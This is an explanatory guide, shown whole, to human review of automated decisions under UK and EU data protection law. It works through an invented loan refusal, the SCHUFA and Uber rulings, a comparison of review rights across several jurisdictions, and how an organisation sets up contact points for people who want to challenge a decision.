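# Human review of automated decisions: contact points, reviewers and staff training

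## What happens when a person challenges an automated decision

In a human review of an automated decision, a person reconsiders a decision made by software at the request of the person it affects. Banks, insurers, employers, landlords and online platforms use software to decide matters such as whether to lend, whom to interview, what premium to charge and whose account to close. In some circumstances, data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom lets the affected person request a human review. The thoroughness of the review can vary widely. An employee with the file, the time and the power to overturn the decision may consider the case afresh, or someone may only repeat the software's answer.

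A person who challenges an automated decision seldom deals with the reviewer directly. They first receive a notice, then call a telephone number or fill in a web form, and usually reach an employee who has never worked with the scoring system. The request can stall at any of these points.

### The loan case

In this invented case, a woman applies on her bank's website for a £6,000 loan to replace her car. Scoring software uses her application form, account history and credit file to calculate a score, which is below the bank's threshold, and refuses her within a minute. No employee looks at the application. She suspects she was refused because the bank's data still show the old balance on a credit card she paid off two months earlier. She telephones the bank and asks for a person to review the decision.

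How much a refused loan applicant can say on the telephone depends on what she learned from the refusal notice. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a loan as an example. In the ICO's view, a borrower might need to know what data the lender processed, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified before she could challenge the decision. The ICO also wants organisations to explain how to challenge a decision when they communicate it. A one-sentence notice that the application did not meet the bank's lending criteria provides neither the details nor the explanation. The applicant cannot tell from it whether her card balance mattered, and she may not realise that someone will review the decision if she asks. A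 bad notice can also create work for the bank, because people who receive unclear information may ask for reviews they did not need.

Next she needs a contact point, meaning the published role, team or channel through which a person reaches a human about a decision. If the notice gives none, she has to call the bank's general number, where the menu may have no option for refused credit. Some callers will give up there, and the bank is unlikely to notice because nobody counts people who give up before making a challenge.

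Suppose she gets through to the call centre. She says there must be some mistake and asks if somebody could have a look, without citing any law. The man who answers has to recognise this as a challenge to a decision and pass it on, together with what she has told him about the card. He can be helpful and still get this wrong. He might sympathise, read the notice back to her and suggest that she apply again in three months, when the same software will score her again. Or he might log a complaint about service, which goes to a team that can apologise but has no power to lend.

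If he passes the request on correctly, it reaches the reviewer, the member of staff who reconsiders the contested decision. The ICO wants this person to have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, suitable training, access to the data the system used, and a duty to consider any new evidence the customer sends. A review can formally take place even if any of these is missing. A reviewer who sees only the score and the threshold can confirm little more than that the score is below the threshold. One who sees the whole file but needs a manager's permission for every reversal may eventually stop asking. Even a well-equipped reviewer may give in to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. In this case the reviewer only has to compare the date on which she repaid the card with the date of the bank's data.

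Under the ICO's draft, the organisation must reply within one month of receiving the request. It can extend this by two months if the request is complex or the person has made several. The month starts on receipt, so any delay in the call centre leaves the reviewer less time. Even after a careful review, a reply such as "We have reviewed your application and our decision stands" is useless to the woman because she can't tell whether anyone checked the card. If the bank grants the loan but leaves the old balance in its records, the error could harm her next application.

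Other customers may have the same problem. The ICO warns in *What is ADM?* (2026), another chapter of the draft, that errors such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people. It therefore advises organisations to record how the human reviewed each decision and to monitor the outcomes. If reviewers regularly change decisions, the system may need repair.

### What the caller may be asking for

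"Can somebody have a look?" may stand for any of four requests, and the woman may not have sorted them out herself.

She may want an explanation. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidelines on explanations in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, the purpose of an explanation is to enable people to check the data and exercise their other rights. The regulator says organisations should always volunteer a general account of how the process works, and should make a specific account of one person's decision available on request. One technique it discusses is to explain how the data would have to change to produce a different outcome. If the answer concerns the card balance, the woman knows which document to send. If it concerns her income, and the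 bank has her income right, she may drop the matter.

Or she may want to add facts, which the law calls making representations. She could send a statement showing that she has cleared the card. The bank could then correct the balance and run the software again, and she might get her loan without any employee having exercised judgement. That would be enough for her, but it would not be a human review, and it would not help an applicant whose data were accurate but whose circumstances did not fit the form. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens on the human role in algorithmic decisions, gives the example of a person whose address field is empty because their residential address is protected. The algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from the gap. Running the software again would repeat the mistake, but a human could find out why the field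 was empty.

The woman asked for a human review, which means that a person reconsiders the decision and could change it. The ICO insists on that possibility. Contesting a decision means challenging it and asking for a different outcome, and the bank owes her a real answer to that request. She presumably wants the £6,000 most, but a reviewer may check everything properly, including the card, and still refuse her because she cannot afford the repayments.

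The ICO lists information, representations, human intervention and contesting the decision as separate safeguards, but accepts that people may in practice exercise the last three at once. This matters most to the employee who answers the phone. If a caller wants several of these things and the employee hears only a request for reasons, he will send an explanation and close the case, leaving the caller's other requests unanswered.

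### Automated and AI-assisted decisions

The bank's refusal was an automated decision because software made it without meaningful human involvement. The ICO points out that simple systems can fall under the rules as well as complex ones, so a fixed rule that rejected everyone below a certain income could qualify. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes using a model's output, such as a score or a recommendation. The bank would have made one if a loan officer had received the score, read the file and then refused the woman, though her letter might have been worded identically.

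The refusal of her loan was also a significant decision, meaning one with legal effects on a person or effects of similar weight. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* gives the refusal of a visa, a permit or housing support as examples of a legal effect. (The UK GDPR is the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.) A refused loan doesn't change the applicant's legal status, so it is significant only if its effects are of similar weight. Hogan Lovells report that the Dutch regulator's draft uses loan applications as an example of a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The ICO thinks that using generative AI to summarise a meeting would rarely have such an effect.

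Under the ICO's draft, British organisations have to establish whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether that decision is significant, and whether it lacks meaningful human involvement. The ICO advises considering these questions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision is likely to look for human involvement in the wrong place. In its hospital example, a system analyses the symptoms and medical history of incoming patients and sorts the patients into urgency categories, which determine who is seen first. The sorting is profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, and using it to triage patients without meaningful human involvement is an automated decision. A doctor who sees a patient two hours later plays a real part in the treatment but had no part in deciding the order of the queue.

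A person can also be involved in a decision in name only. Under the European guidelines quoted by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, organisations cannot avoid the law "by fabricating human involvement", but they may break this rule without meaning to. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, was that many of them "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". An employer that wrongly believes a person made the decision sees no reason to set up a review.

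### Before the decision and after it

Human review takes place after a decision has taken effect, when the affected person asks for it, whereas human involvement comes before. A loan officer who reads the file before the bank refuses an applicant is involved in the decision, and an employee who reopens the file after the applicant phones to challenge the refusal is reviewing it. According to *Automated decision making*, the law firm Burges Salmon's reading of the ICO's draft, involvement counts only if the person looks at the decision while it can still change. Routine spot checks are not review in the ICO's sense because the affected person does not start them.

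The European Data Protection Board's October 2026 notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports the Dutch data protection authority's ruling that Uber had made fully automated decisions about its drivers. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or after low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated some accounts when low reviews persisted. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

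Uber replied publicly that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge deactivations (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). These are separate remedies. If a person examines a fraud alert before the account is closed, an honest driver may lose no income. A later review can reopen the account, but the driver will already have missed work.

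Regulators' inconsistent terms obscure the difference between human involvement in a decision and human review after it. The ICO uses "human intervention" only for the later review and warns readers not to confuse it with human involvement. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens uses "human intervention" mainly for the human part in making a decision, which means that the decision was not solely automated, but also for the right that a person may have afterwards. It considers its advice relevant to that right but did not write the document with it in mind. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), in which the Dutch government announced the final version of the advice, uses the term in the first sense. The ICO's own usage has also varied. In *Automated Decision Making*, an older post on the ICO's blog, Binns and Gallo wrote of "meaningful human reviews"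 where the ICO would now refer to involvement.

A bank could use much of the Dutch regulator's advice for its complaints team, including the material on authority, workload and training, but it would have to adapt it. The typical assessor in that advice considers a case and an algorithm's output before any decision is made, while the reviewer in the loan case is examining a decision the bank has already made, and the customer has said what she thinks is wrong with it.

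### Where the organisational advice began

Much of the British advice on who in an organisation should do what goes back to 2018, when the government asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, for practical guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people affected. The two bodies called the work Project ExplAIn and held citizens' juries and industry roundtables, according to WGPlus. They explored, among other questions, whether people should get the same information about a criminal justice decision as about a healthcare one.

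The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute issued a draft of *Explaining decisions made with AI* in December 2019 and the finished guidance on 20 May 2020. It has separate parts for compliance teams, technical teams and senior management, the last of which covers roles, policies, procedures and documentation. The guidance applies to decisions that AI assists as well as those it makes, so it would cover a loan officer who consults a score as well as software that refuses applicants without human involvement. It was never binding, and the law firm CMS pointed out in its note on the publication, *Explaining AI decisions*, that it is not a statutory code.

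The guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act, which changed the UK rules on automated decisions, became law on 19 June 2025. The ICO (2026) consulted on new draft guidance about those rules from 31 March to 29 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO indicated that a final version would follow in the summer, and a statutory code of practice is not expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account in relevant proceedings.

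## When the law requires a human review

The woman whose bank refused her a £6,000 loan can insist on a human review only if software alone made the decision and it affected her seriously enough. A serious effect is fairly easy to show, since the ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. It is harder to show that software acted alone, because she cannot see how the bank decided. Much of the legal argument is therefore about how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

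### The European rule

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* quotes this wording and notes that the article remains in force in the EU, although Britain has repealed its own version.

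An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs the decision to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify them.

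The phrase "right not to be subject to" left it unclear whether a person had to object first. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case discussed below, by reading Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A bank in the EU that automates refusals without one of the three grounds is breaking the law even if no applicant complains. The right to a human review matters once the bank has a ground, which for a loan is usually the contract. Lawyers still argue over whether a lender needs full automation to sign a contract, and the European Commission has proposed to settle the question in the lenders' favour.

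### The British rule since February 2026

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. The old article therefore still applies if a British lender's software refused someone a loan in January 2026. Fieldfisher's *Article 22 GDPR* reproduces the old text, which gives people the same rights as the EU version to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

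The new articles are in Chapter III of the UK GDPR, *Rights of the data subject*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22C requires the four safeguards, from informing the person to letting them contest the decision, for every significant decision that is solely automated.

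The larger change is that a British organisation no longer needs a contract, a statute or explicit consent to automate most significant decisions. It needs only a lawful basis, which data protection law requires for any use of personal data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO as saying that the amendments change the rules "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

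Two restrictions remain. Article 22B bars automated decisions that use special category data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin, unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and that in either case there is also a substantial public interest. A life insurer whose software reads medical records would have to meet one of these conditions, but a lender whose software reads only bank statements generally would not. The other restriction concerns "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the law approves in advance as being in the public interest. An organisation that relies on this list does not have to weigh its purpose against the person's interests, but it may not automate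 a significant decision on that basis.

The British text is more generous than the European one in one respect, because its four safeguards apply whatever lawful basis the organisation relies on. A claimant refused a benefit under a statute therefore has the same right to human intervention as a customer refused a loan. In the EU, the claimant's right would have to come from the statute itself.

The British safeguards are also easier for a government to change. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* points out that the Act leaves "meaningful" undefined and lets the Secretary of State clarify it through secondary legislation. Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations specifying whether a kind of case has meaningful human involvement, or whether a kind of decision is significant. If a regulation deemed a quick approval click meaningful, everyone whose case ended with such a click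 would lose the right to human review. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve these regulations. The minister can also add to the safeguards and rule out inadequate ways of meeting them, but cannot amend Article 22C.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

In its draft guidance, the ICO expects a person involved in a decision to have much the same authority and understanding as a later reviewer, and to pay much the same attention to the data. These criteria apply to every decision, so if an organisation checks only one file in fifty, the other forty-nine decisions are automated.

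In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager looks at the data and decides to issue a warning. This clearly meets the test of meaningful human involvement. In another, a bank's software analyses a customer's spending and repayments and decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit. That decision lacks meaningful human involvement because a person looks at the case only if the customer later challenges the result.

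Designing the software doesn't count as human involvement either, because the designer worked before any particular applicant applied. Nor does entering an applicant's details if the system then decides. In the ICO's view, the standard for human involvement is higher when a decision relies heavily on profiling, because a reviewer has trouble explaining or challenging a conclusion drawn from a complex profile.

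The draft is less clear about simple rules. According to the ICO, a shop that programs its terminal to reject certain payment cards has made the decision itself, and the terminal only applies it. When a lettings platform weighs a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour before allowing a lease, the system makes the decision, because the outcome depends on an evaluation of the person. A lender's minimum-income rule resembles both cases. A human set the rule, as with the cards, but applying it means judging someone's finances, and the ICO accepts elsewhere that simple systems can come under the provisions. Until the regulator or a court clarifies this, a lender could plausibly argue that either the human or the system makes the decision.

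Organisations also have to judge a decision's significance across many people at once. The same decision may barely affect one customer but seriously harm another. Unless the organisation can confidently tell these customers apart, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to all of them.

### A score that somebody else relies on

In SCHUFA (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice considered a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the figure to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

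The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 where the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA had argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only helped prepare the lender's decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If it had treated the lender as the only decision-maker, the agency would have owed the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. By attributing the decision to the agency, the Court made the company that held the information responsible to the applicant. A later ruling on Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business dealt with how much an applicant can learn about such a calculation.

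A reviewer at the credit agency can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but cannot grant the loan. An applicant may therefore have to persuade the agency first and then go back to the lender. The lender owes her a review under Article 22 only if its refusal was also automated.

The judgment also leaves open what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score clearly does so, while one that treats the score as one consideration among several, and often lends to people with poor scores, probably doesn't. The unclear cases are lenders whose staff look at each file but seldom depart from the score. A reliable test would be to compare their decisions with those the score alone would have produced.

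British courts may take SCHUFA into account but don't have to follow it, because the Court decided it after the end of 2020, when its rulings stopped binding them. The wording of Article 22A suggests that they should look at the part a human played in "the taking of the decision". The duty to consider profiling gives an applicant some basis for arguing that a loan officer who merely reads off a score bought from an agency isn't meaningfully involved. Even if a court accepts that argument, it doesn't have to find that the agency made the decision.

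### Drivers dismissed on suspicion of fraud

Drivers took Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to court in Amsterdam several years before the Dutch regulator fined Uber over its deactivations. Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts after the company's systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said that members of a specialist risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave its judgments on 4 April 2023.

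Uber lost this point on appeal. The judges concluded that human involvement in the deactivations was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its employees contributed or how qualified they were to assess the signals, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers beforehand. The burden of proof matters because a driver can't know what a risk team did. If the company has to prove that a person did something, it can't simply state that a team looked at the case.

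In parallel judgments the court ordered the companies to be more open about how they allocated work and set pay, including Ola's use of earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". This widened the range of decisions that might qualify for human review. Thousands of seemingly trivial ride assignments make up a driver's income. Platform workers in the EU also have separate rights under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026.

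SCHUFA and the Uber ruling concern the same weakness. In SCHUFA, the German case, the person at the end of the process worked for another company, and the Court focused on the score rather than on that person. The Dutch court in the Uber case examined what the person had done, and that person worked inside the company.

### Applicants whom nobody ever sees

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for a job. Software scores them and sends rejections to 1,800 applicants, and a recruiter carefully reads the other 200. The employer may sincerely describe its recruitment as human-led, since a person interviews the candidates and chooses who to hire. But the decision to reject the 1,800 was fully automated.

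The ICO's *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR* advises organisations to identify the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the significant effect and then to ask when the human decision takes place. The page predates the reform, but its method suits the new test just as well. In this case, the recruiter's careful reading of 200 files comes after the rejections and has no influence on them.

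Small changes in design make the answer less certain. The software might rank the 2,000 applications without rejecting any, leaving the recruiter to read from the top until she has enough people to interview. She has the authority to open number 1,500, but she will never get that far. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, an applicant could argue that the employer draws so strongly on the ranking that the ranking is the decision. The ICO's requirement that a human apply the criteria to each decision leads to the same result, since no human considered number 1,500.

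The employer might instead reject everyone who ticks a box saying they have no driving licence. This resembles the payment-card example, and the employer could argue that it made the decision itself when it wrote the question. If that argument succeeded, an applicant who ticked the wrong box would have no right to a human review under Article 22C, although the rejection would hurt her as much as one based on a low score. A sensible employer would let her correct the mistake anyway.

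### The incentive to add a human in name only

All these tests depend on whether a human is involved, which gives organisations a reason to involve one as cheaply as possible. An employee who approves 300 software recommendations an hour costs less than a working review procedure. If the approvals pass as meaningful involvement, the organisation avoids the Article 22C duties to explain each decision, take representations and arrange human intervention. In the EU it also avoids the underlying prohibition. The affected person is then worse off than under open automation, because no human genuinely considers the case before the decision and the person has no right to demand this afterwards.

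There is good evidence that human involvement is sometimes nominal, but less evidence that this is deliberate. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports the ICO's finding that many organisations claiming to include human review in recruitment, and so placing themselves outside the rules, carried it out inconsistently or superficially. As a result, applicants were subject to automated decisions without knowing it. The ICO's own account of the research suggests that many employers had misunderstood their systems, though the effect on rejected applicants is the same either way.

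Courts and regulators look at what the human really does, as the Amsterdam judges did. This works when a case reaches them, but it is a poor deterrent because the people best placed to complain don't know that software made the decision, and the organisation keeps the only record. The British reform may slightly weaken the incentive to pretend that a human decided. A lender that can lawfully automate its refusals gains less from the pretence, although it still saves the cost of the safeguards. The British prohibition remains for decisions involving health or other special category data, so the incentive is unchanged for those decisions.

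*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report that the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, says that many AI-assisted public-sector decisions outside Article 22 will still be subject to human review and transparency obligations. These obligations come from wider data protection law or from other frameworks that bind public bodies. A council tenant may therefore be able to get a human review when a bank customer in the same position cannot. LOTI wants such reviews to be timely, meaningful and competent, and warns against token gestures.

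### What different laws require an organisation to offer

Several other laws provide for something like a human review. They differ most in whether the right applies only if the original decision was automated. The table compares them with the two versions of the GDPR. Organisations must follow the California and Colorado rules in the table from 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who can ask | What the reviewer must be able to do | Deadline | Main limits and exceptions |
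|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Anyone subject to a significant automated decision | Change the decision, using the system's data and the person's own evidence, according to the ICO draft | One month from receipt, with two more for complex or multiple requests | No right if a human was meaningfully involved; separate provisions for law enforcement and the intelligence services |
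| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone subject to a significant automated decision that rests on a contract or explicit consent | Intervene on the organisation's behalf; the article does not list the reviewer's powers | One month, with two more if necessary | If a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person who considers that a significant decision based on a listed high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | No review; the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Critical infrastructure systems; cases where other EU law already gives the right; exceptions in EU or national law |
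| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users whose content or account a platform restricts, and people whose reports of content it turns down | Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, which cannot rest on automated means alone | No fixed period for the reply; people have at least six months to complain | Micro and small platforms |
| California privacy regulations | Consumers, including workers and job applicants, if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and change the decision | 45 days, extendable to 90 | Some tools for hiring, allocating work and setting pay |
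| Quebec, Law 25 | Anyone subject to an exclusively automated decision, however minor | Receive the person's observations and be in a position to review the decision | No specific period | Decisions in which a human took part |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Consumers who suffer an adverse outcome in a major decision that the technology materially influenced | Carry out a meaningful review and reconsider the decision | 30 days for the notice explaining the outcome | Review only as far as commercially reasonable |

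Article 20 of the Digital Services Act is the clearest of these. It covers online platforms that remove posts, limit their visibility, or suspend accounts or payments, and it gives users a free internal complaint procedure. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. Users can complain whether a person or software made the first decision, so a platform can't avoid this duty by having an employee approve its software's suspensions. The article requires human involvement at the complaint stage, though "supervision" by qualified staff could mean less than a fresh review of every complaint.

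The AI Act's Article 86 also applies to decisions in which a person used a model's output. It covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. If our loan applicant lived in France, she could use it even if a loan officer had read her file, provided the officer based the decision on such a system's output. But she would get only an explanation. To have the refusal changed, she would need Article 22 of the GDPR, a consumer complaint or the bank's goodwill. The explanation might help her by showing that the officer had contributed nothing to the decision and that Article 22 therefore applied.

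California's regulations, which the state's privacy agency completed in 2025, let consumers opt out of the use of automated technology for decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer instead. It must name a reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output and has authority to change the decision. It must also tell consumers how to appeal and let them submit information for the reviewer to consider.

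Many businesses will presumably prefer to offer the appeal, because only dissatisfied people are likely to use it. An opt-out requires them to run a manual process for everyone who wants one, including people the software would have approved. The regulations have the same weakness as the European rules, in that they apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. But they define the human involvement that puts a business outside their scope, and they do so in almost the same words they use for the appeal reviewer. A company that involves a human in the decision to avoid offering an appeal must therefore find someone just as capable as an appeal reviewer.

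Quebec's rule has applied since September 2023 and covers automated decisions of any seriousness, from refusing a discount to refusing a mortgage. The organisation must tell the person that the decision was exclusively automated and, on request, explain the reasons and main factors behind it. It must also let the person present observations to a member of staff who can review the decision. The law does not explicitly require this employee to reconsider the decision or reply, so an unhelpful organisation might treat listening as its whole duty.

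Colorado's 2024 AI act would have given people a right to appeal adverse decisions, with human review if technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decision-making technology. The new law covers technology that *materially influences* a decision, so a human signature at the end does not by itself remove the right to review. However, the law makes an exception for reviews that are not commercially reasonable, which could greatly weaken that right. A lender with thousands of refusals a week will be tempted to call individual reconsideration unreasonable, and it is not yet known how the state will respond. Many published summaries still describe the 2024 act, so they are not a reliable basis for planning a procedure in Colorado.

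### The position in December 2026

The British rules are in force, but the guidance on them appears to be unfinished. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the introduction to the draft of 31 March, says that the regulator will withdraw the previous version only when it has finalised the new one. Law firms had reported a summer publication date, but the final text did not appear then, and ICO's *Technology*, its list of guidance in preparation, gives "Winter 2026". On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

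The four safeguards and the test of meaningful involvement are law, but the draft's detailed list of what a reviewer should be able to do is the regulator's interpretation, which it may revise. A bank designing a review procedure now would still be unwise to wait for the final version, because if it ignored the draft, it would have to explain why its own reading of "human intervention" was better.

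The statutory code of practice is further off. Mondaq reports that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a code on AI and automated decisions, which must cover children's data. The regulations impose no new duties on businesses. An independent panel will consider the code, except for national security matters, before it goes to Parliament. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the ICO will have to take the final code into account in its enforcement decisions. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), published on 9 November, still described the code as forthcoming.

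Article 22 remains unchanged in the EU, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The proposed text would replace the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a statement that organisations may take such decisions on the three existing grounds. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. That would end the argument over whether automation is necessary for a lender that has enough loan officers. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

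The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the Council's main changes to the GDPR, including those on pseudonymised data, research and breach notification, but does not mention Article 22. Because it is only a summary, this omission does not show whether the member states dropped the Commission's amendment or accepted it. The Council's text is not law. The European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported the vote, and the institutions then have to agree on a common wording.

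The part of the package that deals with AI has moved faster. The EU adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July and moved the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the listed uses that Article 86 depends on, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, so a claimant might argue that the right to an explanation already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in that chapter, and without them it is hard to say which decisions the right covers. Most deployers will probably plan for December 2027.

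### Whether people should have a right to contest at all

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban made the fullest case for a right to contest automated decisions in *The Right to Contest AI*, published in the Columbia Law Review in 2021. They wrote mainly for Americans, whose proposals for regulating AI tended to rely on audits, impact assessments and other checks on whole systems. These checks can show that a scoring model is accurate on average, and may lead a company to repair it, but they don't help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debt.

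Kaminski and Urban draw on the American tradition of due process, under which the state must generally give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes something important from them. They argue that letting people challenge decisions can make those decisions more accurate, since the affected person often knows facts that the system lacks. They also argue that it respects people's dignity, because they take part in the decision instead of simply being its object. In their view, challenges also put pressure on organisations to justify their rules, and people are more likely to accept a bad outcome if they had a fair opportunity to dispute it.

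Kaminski and Urban point to private businesses that already handle disputes under legal rules, in answer to the objection that a bank isn't a government and shouldn't have to hold hearings. American card issuers have to investigate billing errors that customers report, and online services process challenges to copyright removals. These schemes differ in how precisely the law sets the procedure and in whether it also sets a substantive standard for deciding who is right. Kaminski and Urban warn that if the law grants a right to contest but provides neither, the company has to invent both. Article 22 of the GDPR comes close to this, since it entitles the loan applicant to contest her refusal without specifying what would make the refusal wrong.

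Their analysis explains why the card-balance case is comparatively easy. The woman can point to a fact that the bank can check, and data protection law already requires accurate data. An applicant who says that the model gives too much weight to her postcode has no comparable standard to appeal to, unless she can show unlawful discrimination. Even a sympathetic reviewer might have no basis for departing from the score.

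Supporters of the looser British rule can accept all this and still object to a general prohibition, because some automated decisions are useful only if they are immediate. The ICO gives the example of software that freezes a bank account on suspicion of fraud. A freeze is a serious matter for an innocent customer, but it may protect a defrauded customer's savings, and no employee could check every suspicious payment in time. Under the European rule, the bank must justify the freeze on one of three grounds, two of which (contract and consent) were hardly designed for it. The British rule lets the bank act first, provided that it has a lawful basis and the customer can then reach a human who can lift the freeze.

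Under a permissive rule, staff also spend their time on the people who want a review. Most applicants whom software approves don't want anyone to look at their file. An organisation that must have a human review every case will either pay for many needless checks or, more probably, ask its staff to check too quickly to notice problems. It may do better to automate openly and spend the money on proper reviews for the few who object.

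The weakness in this case is that it relies on people to object. They have to learn that software made the decision, understand that they can challenge it and have the time and confidence to do so, often while they are short of money or out of work. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) notes that fully automated hiring decisions are still much more restricted in the EU than in Britain, where employers may now use them widely unless special category data are involved. A rejected job applicant in Britain therefore depends more on the later review, which some employers do not realise they must provide. Kaminski and Urban's right has the same limitation, so they present it as an addition to regulating whole systems, not a substitute.

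On balance, the British approach is defensible for decisions that an organisation can quickly undo, such as freezing an account or refusing a credit limit, but it is much harder to defend when a job has gone to someone else before the review starts.

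## How a person reaches a human: the contact point

How soon a review starts depends on whether the affected person can find someone to ask. In the loan case, the contact point might be a telephone line, a form in the bank's app and a postal address, all leading to one lending review team. The staff who run the contact point have to receive the challenge, confirm receipt to the customer, pass the challenge to someone who can decide it, and make sure she gets the result.

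If the bank doesn't confirm that it has received the woman's request, she won't know whether to ring again. If a reviewer corrects her record but nobody tells her, she may borrow the £6,000 elsewhere at a higher rate.

### The responsibility explanation

The responsibility explanation, one of six types of explanation in guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, covers who develops and manages a system and whom to contact for a human review. An applicant refused by a loan officer knows whose decision it was, but when software is involved, a data team, a credit policy team and a vendor may all have contributed, and she can't tell which of them to ask. According to the guidance, using AI should not reduce accountability, so she should still get an explanation from whoever is accountable for the system.

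Much of the responsibility explanation covers the roles involved at each stage, what they do, who is ultimately accountable and which outside suppliers took part. An applicant with a wrong card balance has little use for most of this. She needs the practical part, which explains how to request a review or object to the use of AI, whom to contact and what will happen next. Under "next steps", the guidance gives three examples of what to tell her.

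The bank should tell the person how long a review usually takes. The law sets the outer limit, but if most reviews take a week, someone who needs a car for work will plan differently than if they took a month. If the bank needs longer than a month, the ICO's draft requires it to tell the person before the month is over and explain why.

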